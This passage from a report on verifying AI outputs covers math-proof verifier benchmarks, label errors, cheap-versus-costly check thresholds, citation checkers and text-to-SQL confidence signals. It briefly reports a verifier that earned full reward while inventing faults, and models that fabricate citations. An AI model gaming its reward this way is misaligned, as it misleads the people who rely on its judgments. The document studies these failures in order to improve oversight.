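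Used as a gate, this panel would pass 1,043 answers, 98.8% of them right, and withhold nearly half of all answers. Using it to prompt revision reduced yield far less. When the generator retried the flagged problems with the panel's diagnosis, it fixed 181 wrong answers and made 18 right ones wrong, which raised overall accuracy to 88.5%. When it was told only which steps were suspect, it fixed 146 and made 27 wrong. The diagnosis therefore helped, but some of the improvement may come from having a second attempt.

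### Hard2Verify

*Hard2Verify* (Pandit, Xu and colleagues at Salesforce, 2025) is a widely used test of whether verifiers can find errors in the work of strong models. GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 wrote step-by-step solutions to 80 problems from ten recent olympiads. After filtering, 200 solutions with 1,860 steps remained. More than three-quarters of the solutions were to open-ended problems, so a verifier could not rely on remembering the answer.

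Mathematicians, most of them with advanced degrees, judged every step with the official solution at hand, and reviewers checked the labels three times. The work took over 500 hours. A step counted as wrong if it contained a mistake, lacked enough justification, or depended on an earlier mistake. By this standard, 1,080 steps were right and 780 were wrong. Claude Sonnet 4 got more than half of its steps right but only four of its 72 solutions entirely right.

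The verifiers had three tasks: judge every step, judge the whole solution (which counts as wrong if any step is wrong), and find the first wrong step. The table shows the balanced F1 of some of the 29 verifiers.

| Verifier | Every step | Whole solution | First wrong step |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 85.8 | 89.5 | 69.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 83.1 | 85.5 | 52.5 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 74.6 | 83.7 | 60.6 |
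| Claude Sonnet 4 | 60.4 | 73.4 | 39.3 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B | 35.5 | 64.9 | 37.3 |
| GPT-4.1 | 24.7 | 33.6 | 21.3 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 18.4 | 28.2 | 2.5 |

The weak verifiers failed because they marked almost everything correct. Judging by its scores, Llama-3.3-70B accepted about 98% of the right steps and 90% of the wrong ones. One verifier approved a step that made a general claim but proved it only for a single input. Scores for whole solutions are higher partly because a verifier gets credit for rejecting a bad solution even if it misidentifies the faulty step.

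Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B, a trained process verifier, scored 78.3 at finding the first error on ProcessBench but 37.3 on Hard2Verify, which has harder problems and solutions from stronger generators. Older tests such as ProcessBench had not revealed this weakness.

Verifiers judged steps better when they reasoned longer. Going from low to high effort raised gpt-oss-120b's score from 61.5 to 74.6 and gpt-oss-20b's from 59.7 to 70.9. Taking a majority vote over as many as 16 low-effort checks by gpt-oss-20b hardly helped. Wang and colleagues later found a likely reason when they tried voting in their panels of judges. The judges rarely flagged the same step, so a vote threw out real faults that only one judge had noticed. Pooling every fault that any judge reported worked much better.

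The same team published the newest results on Hard2Verify in August 2026. With the original prompt, GPT-5.4 scored 85.3, no better than GPT-5 ten months earlier. With the team's own prompt, which asks for specific faults and evidence, GPT-5.4 scored 83.9, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 73.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 69.5. Three copies of gpt-oss-120b that debated their findings scored 82.3, at about a sixth of the cost of a single Opus 4.6 run.

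The results don't show that Gemini got worse between versions 2.5 and 3.1, because the prompts differ. A model asked to list faults may name the original mistake but skip the steps that depend on it, and Hard2Verify counts those steps as wrong too. With only 200 solutions, the scores are also uncertain by about 3 points either way for GPT-5.4 and up to 7 for other models.

### AdvancedMathBench

A verifier can reject a wrong proof for a bad reason. DeepSeek, for example, found that its early verifier could earn full reward while inventing faults. Hard2Verify checks where a verifier reports an error but not the reason it gives. *ADVANCEDMATHBENCH* (Kong, Wu and colleagues, July 2026) presents a test that grades the reasons as well. Its verifier part is called VerifierBench, but it is unrelated to the VerifierBench in which models write checking programs.

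The dataset contains 888 model-written proofs, on problems from undergraduate courses up to doctoral qualifying exams. Experts read each proof to the end and separated fatal errors from ones that a small correction would fix. Labelling only the first error would have put too much weight on trivial slips, which often come before the error that invalidates the proof.

The first score is based only on the verifier's verdict. For the second, gpt-oss-120b compares the verifier's explanation with the experts' analysis. Its judgments on this task matched those of experts 96.7% of the time. The table compares the strictest and most lenient models.

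| Verifier | Valid proofs accepted | Invalid proofs rejected | Invalid proofs rejected for sound reasons | Balanced F1, verdict only | Balanced F1, reasons graded |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 78.1% | 70.6% | 55.8% | 74.1 | 65.1 |
| GPT-5.5, xhigh effort | 78.9% | 73.3% | 55.1% | 76.0 | 64.9 |
| GLM-5.2 | 82.5% | 66.9% | 51.5% | 73.9 | 63.3 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.0% | 49.0% | 39.1% | 64.4 | 55.2 |
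| Claude Opus 4.8 | 96.4% | 37.9% | 35.0% | 54.4 | 51.0 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 95.2% | 38.7% | 32.0% | 55.0 | 47.9 |

GPT-5.5 gave a wrong or incomplete explanation for about a quarter of its correct rejections. This matters little if the verifier is only used to accept or reject outputs, but it matters a lot if its explanations are used to revise them.

Models that were better at writing proofs were also better at rejecting bad ones. On 31 exam problems that appear in both halves of the benchmark, the rank correlation across 11 models was 0.78. But the better provers also tended to reject more valid proofs, so proving ability was a poor predictor of the overall score. In 94 of the 95 valid proofs it rejected, GPT-5.5 had treated something harmless, such as a conventional omission, as a real error.

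These percentages are probably higher than the models' failure rates on ordinary proofs would be. Kong and colleagues dropped the clear cases and kept proofs on which another model's repeated checks disagreed. This makes the test better at separating strong verifiers from weak ones but less representative of normal work.

*Evidence-First Agentic Verification*, from October 2026, tested newer models as verifiers of agents' work. Claude Fable 5.1 reached an F1 of 0.95 and Claude Opus 5 reached 0.93. The set-up around the model made a much larger difference. GPT-5.6 Sol was 97% accurate in the best set-up and 53% accurate in the worst, so a score measures the whole checking system, not just the model.

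### Why a score goes out of date

A verifier's error rates depend on the problems and on the generator. In Zhou and colleagues' experiments, verifiers accepted a smaller share of correct solutions as the problems got harder, while the share of wrong solutions they rejected showed no clear trend. The paper's examples suggest that a verifier often solves the problem itself and compares its answer with the one it is checking. Its own answer is more likely to be wrong on a hard problem, which can lead it to reject a correct solution. A test on easy problems can therefore overstate how well a verifier will recognise correct solutions in use.

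Stronger generators mainly raised the rate at which verifiers accepted wrong answers. In the mathematics part of *Variation in Verification*, which Gupta and Joshi cite, the verifier Qwen2.5-72B rejected 68% of the wrong solutions by Llama-3.1-8B but only 17% of those by the stronger Qwen3-32B. The comparison used only problems that every generator sometimes got wrong, so the stronger model's errors did not simply come from harder problems.

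If the verifier accepted 90% of right answers from both models, its acceptance would multiply the odds that an answer is right by 2.8 for Llama and by less than 1.1 for Qwen3. If Llama were right 40% of the time and Qwen3 80%, the share of right answers would rise to 65% among Llama's accepted answers but only to 81% among Qwen3's.

This may be because, in their wrong solutions, weak models tended to contradict themselves, which is easy to notice. Strong models instead made a mistake early, such as missing a case, and then reasoned consistently from it.

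It is easy to read too much into the figure because it compares two different models, not one model before and after training. The stronger model also comes from the same developer as the verifier, and verifiers are more lenient towards related models, which may explain part of the drop. The general pattern is better supported, because it appeared with nearly all the verifiers and in all three subjects, though it was weaker when the verifiers were reasoning models. Pandit and colleagues found something similar. For every verifier they compared, the easiest errors to catch were those by Claude Sonnet 4, the weakest of their three generators.

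A developer who upgrades the generator should therefore test the verifier again on the new generator's answers. The developer should also retest the verifier's prompt when the task changes. *The Hidden Signal of Verifier Strictness* (2026) found that verifier prompts tuned on one benchmark did not transfer well to another.

### Wrong labels in the tests

Gupta and Joshi report that about 20% of the labels in PRM800K, OpenAI's set of human step labels, and 11% of the reference solutions in HumanEval are wrong. Such errors can make a good verifier look worse than a bad one. Suppose a test has 500 proofs labeled valid, but the experts missed a fatal error in 50 of them. A perfect verifier rejects those 50 and scores 90% on the proofs labeled valid, while a verifier that accepts everything scores 100%.

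*Pessimistic Verification for Open Ended Math Questions* (2025) examined proofs that annotators had labelled valid but language models had rejected. Most of the proofs that GPT-5 mini and stronger models rejected did contain a critical error. Many of the smaller models' objections were unfounded.

Label errors also distort the results more when the generator is strong. If it gets 95 of 100 answers right and the answer key wrongly fails one of them, one of the six answers marked wrong is actually right, and a verifier that accepts it is counted as making an error. With a generator that gets 40 right, the same mistake in the key affects only one of 61 answers marked wrong. Label errors like this could cause some of the fall from 68% to 17%, but the answer key would have to be very bad to explain most of it.

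Careful experts can also disagree. In Ospanov and colleagues' study, two graders marked solutions on a scale from 0 to 7. They gave the same mark to 58% of solutions and came within one point of each other on 85%. In *Evaluating Research-Level Math Proofs via Strict Step-Level Verification*, the verifier rejected a proof that divided by numbers that could be zero under the stated assumptions. The expert had accepted the proof because those numbers are positive in typical applications. Whether the verifier was wrong depends on how strictly one reads the problem.

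*Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* (Barkallah, Bailey et al., 2026) uses two other sources of labels. The first is 100 research papers whose authors later announced an error. Those errors are real, but the papers may contain others, so some of a verifier's apparent false alarms could be correct. The second is a set of AI-written research proofs, each reviewed by two or three referees. The researchers kept only proofs on which the referees agreed, which left 13 flawed proofs and three correct ones. These labels are more trustworthy, but with only three correct proofs, one wrong rejection changes the false-alarm rate by 33 percentage points.

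GPT-5.4 did not beat GPT-5 on Hard2Verify, which may mean that verifiers have stopped improving on such proofs, or that both models are close to the highest score that errors in the labels allow. Experts could find out which by rechecking the steps where the strongest models agree with each other but not with the label.

### What a report on a verifier should state

Gupta and Joshi propose a reporting protocol for verifiers used in training. Much of it applies to any verifier, and the other tests suggest some additions. A good report states:

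- the model version, prompt, effort setting and threshold, and what the verifier could see;
- which generators wrote the answers, and what share were right;
- who or what made the labels, how often experts agreed, and how many labels changed on review;
- the acceptance rates for right and wrong answers, with counts and uncertainty, for each generator and level of difficulty;
- how often the verifier gave no usable verdict, and how it handled inputs designed to fool it;
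- whether the faults it named were real, if anyone will act on them;
- the effect on the whole system, including yield, harmful flips and cost.

The counts matter because a verifier can get a perfect score on a small test by luck. The verifier that rejected the proof with the possible zeros also caught all ten invalid proofs in its test. Even if it usually missed a quarter of such proofs, it would have a 6% chance of catching all ten.

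## What do trust layers add in deployed systems?

A trust layer mostly sorts a model's outputs and corrects few of them. It releases some, sends others back for another attempt, and withholds the rest or passes them to a person. Released outputs are right more often, but the system answers fewer questions or gives people more to review. When errors are rare, even a good check can flag far more sound outputs than faulty ones, so a company may not have enough reviewers to use it.

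### One record through the pipeline

Suppose a drug company uses a model to turn doctors' letters into safety records. One letter is about a 64-year-old woman who was taking a blood-pressure drug when she started an antibiotic. Three days later she had a rash and nausea, which the doctor blames on the antibiotic. The model's record gives her age as 46, lists the blood-pressure drug as the cause, omits the nausea, and cites a nonexistent paper on similar cases.

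The record then goes through four checks.

| Check | What it can catch | What it lets through |
|---|---|---|
| Format: a program tests that each field has the right type and a possible value | An empty field, or an age of 460 | All four errors, because the record is well formed |
| Source: a program or a second model looks for each value in the letter | The wrong age | Perhaps the wrong drug, since the letter mentions it too |
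| Citation: a program looks the paper up in databases | The invented paper | A real paper that doesn't support the claim |
| Confidence: several runs vote, or a separate model judges the record | The wrong drug, if the runs disagree or the judge notices | A mistake that every run makes and the judge shares |

All four checks will probably fail to catch the missing nausea, because each starts from what the record contains. None of them can find a mistake the doctor made in the letter. A company with written rules about which reactions to report could add a policy check like Amazon's, but that check would start from the same incomplete record.

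The system then has to decide what to do with the record. Retrying makes sense when the age is wrong, because the system can show the model the exact mismatch. It makes less sense when the confidence score is low, because a system that retries until something passes will eventually release errors on hard cases. If the letter doesn't give an age, the system should leave the field empty. A dispute over which drug caused the rash should go to a person.

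Some checks test the whole system before release. InfoQ's *Engineering Around Non-Determinism* describes a design for software that drafts banks' reports of suspicious transactions. Developers test each new version against a fixed set of cases with known answers, and a *release gate* blocks the version if it does badly. This would catch a prompt change that made every draft worse, but not a single bad draft after release, so the design also checks drafts against stored facts and has a person review them.

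### Six layers on extracted records

In the November 2026 test that InfoQ published, fixed rules did better than checks by paid models. Voting and self-correction only withheld doubtful records, and the quality of the first extraction limited how many good records the pipeline could return.

That limit exists because the checks run after extraction. If the model overlooks 15 of every 100 side effects in the letters, even perfect checking of its records leaves at most 85. InfoQ therefore advises developers to fix the extraction step before adding checks. Fixing it includes setting the generator's reasoning budget.

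The other advice is to replace generation with lookups where possible. If the company already has the woman's date of birth in a database, a program can calculate her age instead of the model. A lookup gives the same result every time and takes very little computation. When there is no match, it can return an error, whereas a model may make up an answer. A lookup can still return the wrong patient's age if the letter has the wrong patient number.

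Microsoft (2026) describes a design in which the model answers only specific questions about each log entry, such as which section of a report it belongs in. A program then builds every record from the original log and adds only the fields that the model had to supply. The model can still put an entry in the wrong section, but it can't change the entry's time or text.

The InfoQ result is one practitioner's test of one pipeline. It was probably a course project, since InfoQ's *Engineering on Shifting Ground* presents final projects from an AI engineering course, including one on extracting drug side effects. Another extractor, set of documents or voting rule could change the order of the six layers. Voting recovers accuracy in mathematics, but a model that misreads a letter may well misread it the same way on every run.

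### When to pay for the costly check

A company that can't afford to have an expert read every record needs a rule for choosing which ones the expert reads. In *When to Trust the Cheap Check*, Kiyani, Noorani and colleagues (2026) derived such a rule for a system with a cheap check and a costly one. The cheap check, such as a scoring model, gives each answer a score *w* between 0 and 1. The system then accepts the answer, rejects it, or runs the costly check and follows its result.

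Suppose the scores are calibrated, so that 80% of answers with a score of 0.8 are right. Let the costly check cost 1 unit, a wrong answer that the system accepts cost *a* units, and a right answer that it rejects cost *b* units. The expected costs are then:

- *a* × (1 − *w*) for accepting;
- *b* × *w* for rejecting;
- 1 for checking.

The system should choose the option with the lowest expected loss. It should therefore accept an answer if the score is above 1 − 1/*a*, reject it if the score is below 1/*b*, and otherwise check it. If accepting an error is as bad as running 20 checks (*a* = 20) and losing a right answer is as bad as running five (*b* = 5), the system accepts above 0.95, rejects below 0.20 and checks everything in between. If both kinds of error do little enough harm compared with the burden of a check, the middle range disappears and checking is never worthwhile.

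Calibration alone does not make the cheap check useful. If the generator is right 70% of the time and the cheap check scores every answer 0.7, it is calibrated, but at these prices every answer still goes to the expert. The savings come from scores near 0 or 1, a property Kiyani and colleagues call *sharpness*.

Real scores are often badly calibrated, and the mix of questions changes over time. Kiyani and colleagues therefore designed an algorithm that moves both thresholds as results come in. The company sets a target for each of two error rates:

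- *incorrect acceptance*, the share of wrong answers that the system accepts without the costly check;
- *incorrect rejection*, the share of right answers that it rejects without the costly check.

Suppose the algorithm aims to accept only 5% of wrong answers. Each time the resource-intensive check finds a wrong answer, the algorithm adjusts the acceptance threshold, raising it by 0.95 of a step if the answer scored above it and lowering it by 0.05 of a step if the answer scored below. These adjustments balance when 5% of wrong answers score above the threshold.

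The algorithm also sends a small random share of the confident cases to the strong check, because it could not otherwise detect mistakes among them. If it checks one confident case in ten, it counts each result ten times. With high probability, both error rates stay close to their targets, regardless of which questions come in or how inaccurate the weak check is. The possible gap between the error rates and their targets shrinks as the system handles more cases, but it shrinks more slowly if random checks are rare.

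The first target limits the share of wrong answers that get through. The share of accepted answers that are wrong also depends on how often the generator makes mistakes, so a company that cares about precision has to set the target with its own generator's error rate in mind.

In one experiment, a model proposed digits for small Sudoku puzzles, one at a time. A single wrong digit can make a puzzle unsolvable. The table shows the results when the researchers set the same target for both error rates.

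| Method | Puzzles solved | Costly checks per puzzle |
|---|---|---|
| Costly check on every step | 44.2% | 5.32 |
| Both targets at 1% | 43.1% | 2.87 |
| Both targets at 5% | 42.1% | 2.06 |
| Both targets at 10% | 39.0% | 1.24 |
| Both targets at 30% | 34.5% | 0.68 |
| Cheap check only | 33.6% | 0 |

At 5%, the system got about 80% of the benefit of the stronger check with 39% of the calls. The reduction in calls was smaller on the hardest MATH problems, where the weaker check's scores were less decisive. The system solved 60% of those problems with two strong checks per problem, compared with 63.5% with 2.8 per problem.

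The guarantee holds on average over all cases. If a quarter of a system's wrong answers concern children's doses, the system could accept one in five of those and no other wrong answers, and still meet a 5% target. Kiyani and colleagues suggest thresholds that depend on the question as well as the score, but leave this for later work. They also assume that the costly check is always right, although all human reviewers make mistakes.

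### Checking citations

Citations are among the easier things to check in an AI-written document, since databases list most published papers. But Kim, Brendel and Reizinger (2026) found in *HALLMARK* that most automatic checkers raise too many false alarms to be practical. They assembled 2,526 real and fake bibliography entries. The fakes included invented papers, real titles with the wrong authors, and titles that differed from a real one by a word or two.

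The next table shows how often several checkers flagged fake and real entries in the main test set. The last column shows the share of flags that would be correct if 2% of entries were fake, a rate Kim and colleagues consider realistic. The simplest checker only tests whether a DOI, a permanent identifier for a publication, leads anywhere.

| Checker | Fake entries flagged | Real entries flagged | Share of flags that are right |
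|---|---|---|---|
| DOI lookup | 22% | 4% | 9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 48% | 5% | 16% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 91% | 15% | 11% |
| GPT-5.4 | 77% | 23% | 6% |
| GPT-5.1 | 84% | 41% | 4% |
| GPT-5.1 with database lookups | 97% | 48% | 4% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 91% | 70% | 3% |
| Rule-based checker, then Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 99% | 4% | 35% |

If one of a paper's 50 references were fake, Opus 4.7 would flag eight or nine references. Someone would have to look up each one, and a mistaken flag could mean accusing an honest author. Gemini 2.5 Pro would flag about three, but it would miss the fake half the time.

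Giving GPT-5.1 access to databases raised the share of fake entries it caught but did not reduce its false alarms. The model tended to flag an entry as soon as one database had no record of it, but each database leaves out many real papers. Suppose three databases each lack 15% of real papers, independently of one another. A checker that flags entries missing from any of the three will flag 39% of real papers, while one that flags only entries missing from all three will flag 0.3%. Kim and colleagues recommend flagging only entries that all the databases lack and having a person check those that only one lacks.

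The best result came from a cascade with the same three-way structure as Kiyani and colleagues' rule. A rule-based program first marks each entry as verified, fake or uncertain. Only the uncertain entries go to a language model, which can run up to five lookups, and the system flags any that remain unresolved. The team developed the rule-based program alongside the benchmark, so they treat its results as an upper limit. On a second set of entries, the cascade flagged about 6% of the real ones. At that rate, the share of flags that are correct would fall to about a quarter.

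Several things can make a checker worse after a company has adopted it. Many models wrongly flag papers published after their training data ends. GPT-5.1's false alarm rate rose from 41% to 76% on such papers, while Opus 4.7's hardly changed. Rewording the prompt moved the false alarm rate by 10 to 37 percentage points. Hosted models can also change without notice. Opus 4.7 flagged 7% of real entries in May 2026 and 15% of the same entries in September.

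People disagree about what counts as a fake citation. If a citation lists a real paper under the wrong conference, some would call it invented and others careless. When Kim and colleagues counted flags on such entries as false alarms, the rule-based program alone did better than the cascade.

All these checkers test whether the cited work exists and its details are right. Someone or something still has to read the work to find out whether it supports the claim.

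### Deciding when to trust a database query

Some companies let staff question a database in ordinary language, which a model translates into SQL, the standard database query language. *Building Reliable Agentic AI Systems* describes one such system, Bayer's PRINCE, which combines these queries with document search to draw on decades of drug safety studies.

Wrong queries are hard to notice because they can still run and return a plausible number. For example, a model asked for the average order in 2025 might leave out the year and average every order on record. *What Predicts Correctness in Text-to-SQL?* (Richardson, 2026) found that whether a query ran and returned any rows predicted its correctness no better than chance.

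Richardson had GPT-4o-mini write eight queries for each of 800 questions about eight databases, and took the most common query. He counted it as right if it returned the same result as a query written by a person, which it did 45% of the time. He then compared signals by AUROC, which here is the chance that a right query scores higher than a wrong one.

| Signal | AUROC |
|---|---|
| The query runs and returns rows | 0.50 |
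| Agreement among the results of the eight queries | 0.61 |
| The model's stated confidence after reviewing its query | 0.64 |
| The model's own token probabilities | 0.67 |
| Agreement among the texts of the eight queries | 0.68 |
| GPT-4o-mini as a separate judge | 0.72 |
| GPT-4o as judge | 0.77 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 as judge | 0.78 |
| GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.6 combined | 0.82 |

Stated confidence was nearly useless for deciding which queries to accept. After one round of self-review, GPT-4o-mini was at least 90% confident in 99% of its queries, and 47% of those were right. Agreement across eight samples also failed, and it was least useful on the simpler queries, where the model often made the same mistake in all eight. A judge could catch some of these mistakes because it compared the calculation in the query with the one the question asked for. It was especially good on questions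 about ratios and percentages, where the generator made many of its errors.

Combining the two companies' judges helped because they tended to make different mistakes. After calibration, their joint score differed from the true chance that a query was right by only three percentage points on average, so a developer could use it in a rule like the one with two thresholds.

Richardson also tested *selective answering*, in which the system answers only when its score is high enough. He set the threshold on half of the questions and measured the results on the other half. When the score combined all the signals and the error limit was 30%, the system answered 27% of questions and got 24% of those wrong. Out of 100 questions, that is about 21 right answers and six wrong, compared with 45 right and 55 wrong if it answers everything. No threshold on agreement alone could meet the 30% limit.

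An error rate of 24% is still far too high for most business uses, and it was that high mainly because the generator was weak. A more accurate generator would help, though its errors may be harder to spot. When GPT-4.1-mini wrote the queries, GPT-4o-mini's AUROC as a judge fell from 0.72 to 0.68, not far above the 0.64 for agreement.

A company that always uses the same databases could train its own, cheaper verifier. Richardson's trained verifiers reached an AUROC of 0.77 to 0.80 on databases they had seen in training, about as good as GPT-4o. On new databases they scored only 0.66 to 0.67, while GPT-4o scored 0.71. More varied training data and a larger model did not close the gap.

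### Do human reviewers catch the errors?

Most of these designs send the hard cases to a person, but none of the three studies measured how well people handle them. The nearest evidence comes from scientific publishing. Kim and colleagues cite an audit of the 4,841 papers that the NeurIPS conference accepted in 2025. GPTZero, a company that sells AI detection tools, ran the audit and found invented citations in 53 papers that had passed expert review.

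The audit doesn't measure the reviewers' error rate, because it leaves out any papers they rejected over invented citations. Reviewers also mainly judge the research, and few would look up every reference. Still, the case shows that an expert's general reading can miss an error that a simple lookup would expose. In the drug example, a reviewer would probably notice the wrong drug if asked which drug the doctor blames and shown the sentence from the letter, but might miss it if asked only to approve or reject the record.

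False alarms can tire a reviewer. If only 11% of flags are right, as with Opus 4.7 and citations, a reviewer who dismisses every flag without looking will be right 89% of the time, so a manager who tracks only accuracy won't notice that the reviewer has stopped checking. One remedy is to add known errors to the queue and count how many the reviewer catches, as researchers do when they test a verifier model.

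Including the suspected fault in the flag can also help the reviewer, since confirming a fault is easier than finding one, as DeepSeek's experts noticed. But a wrong explanation could lead the reviewer to look in the wrong place.

Reviewers who see only flagged outputs learn nothing about the errors the checks missed. Kiyani and colleagues' algorithm addresses this with random checks, and a company can do the same by hand. If people review 300 randomly chosen outputs that passed every check and find no errors, the true error rate among passed outputs is probably below 1%, provided the reviewers rarely miss errors.

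Some companies have a second AI review the first one's output. *Business leaders are using AI to cross-check AI outputs* (Woollacott, 2026) reports a survey of UK business leaders by the research company GWI. In the survey, 56% said they had made a major decision based on AI output that later turned out to be wrong or misleading, and 84% had seen at least one bad consequence of inaccurate output in their business. These figures are self-reported and don't show whether the companies that used a second AI made fewer mistakes.

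Woollacott's headline calls using a second model to check the first "an accident waiting to happen", which seems too harsh. A second model from another company was the best single judge of database queries in Richardson's test, in line with Lu and colleagues' results. The danger is treating the second model's approval as proof, because models share many errors. A company that relies on two models should have people check a sample of the outputs that both approved, because it would otherwise never see the errors that both missed.
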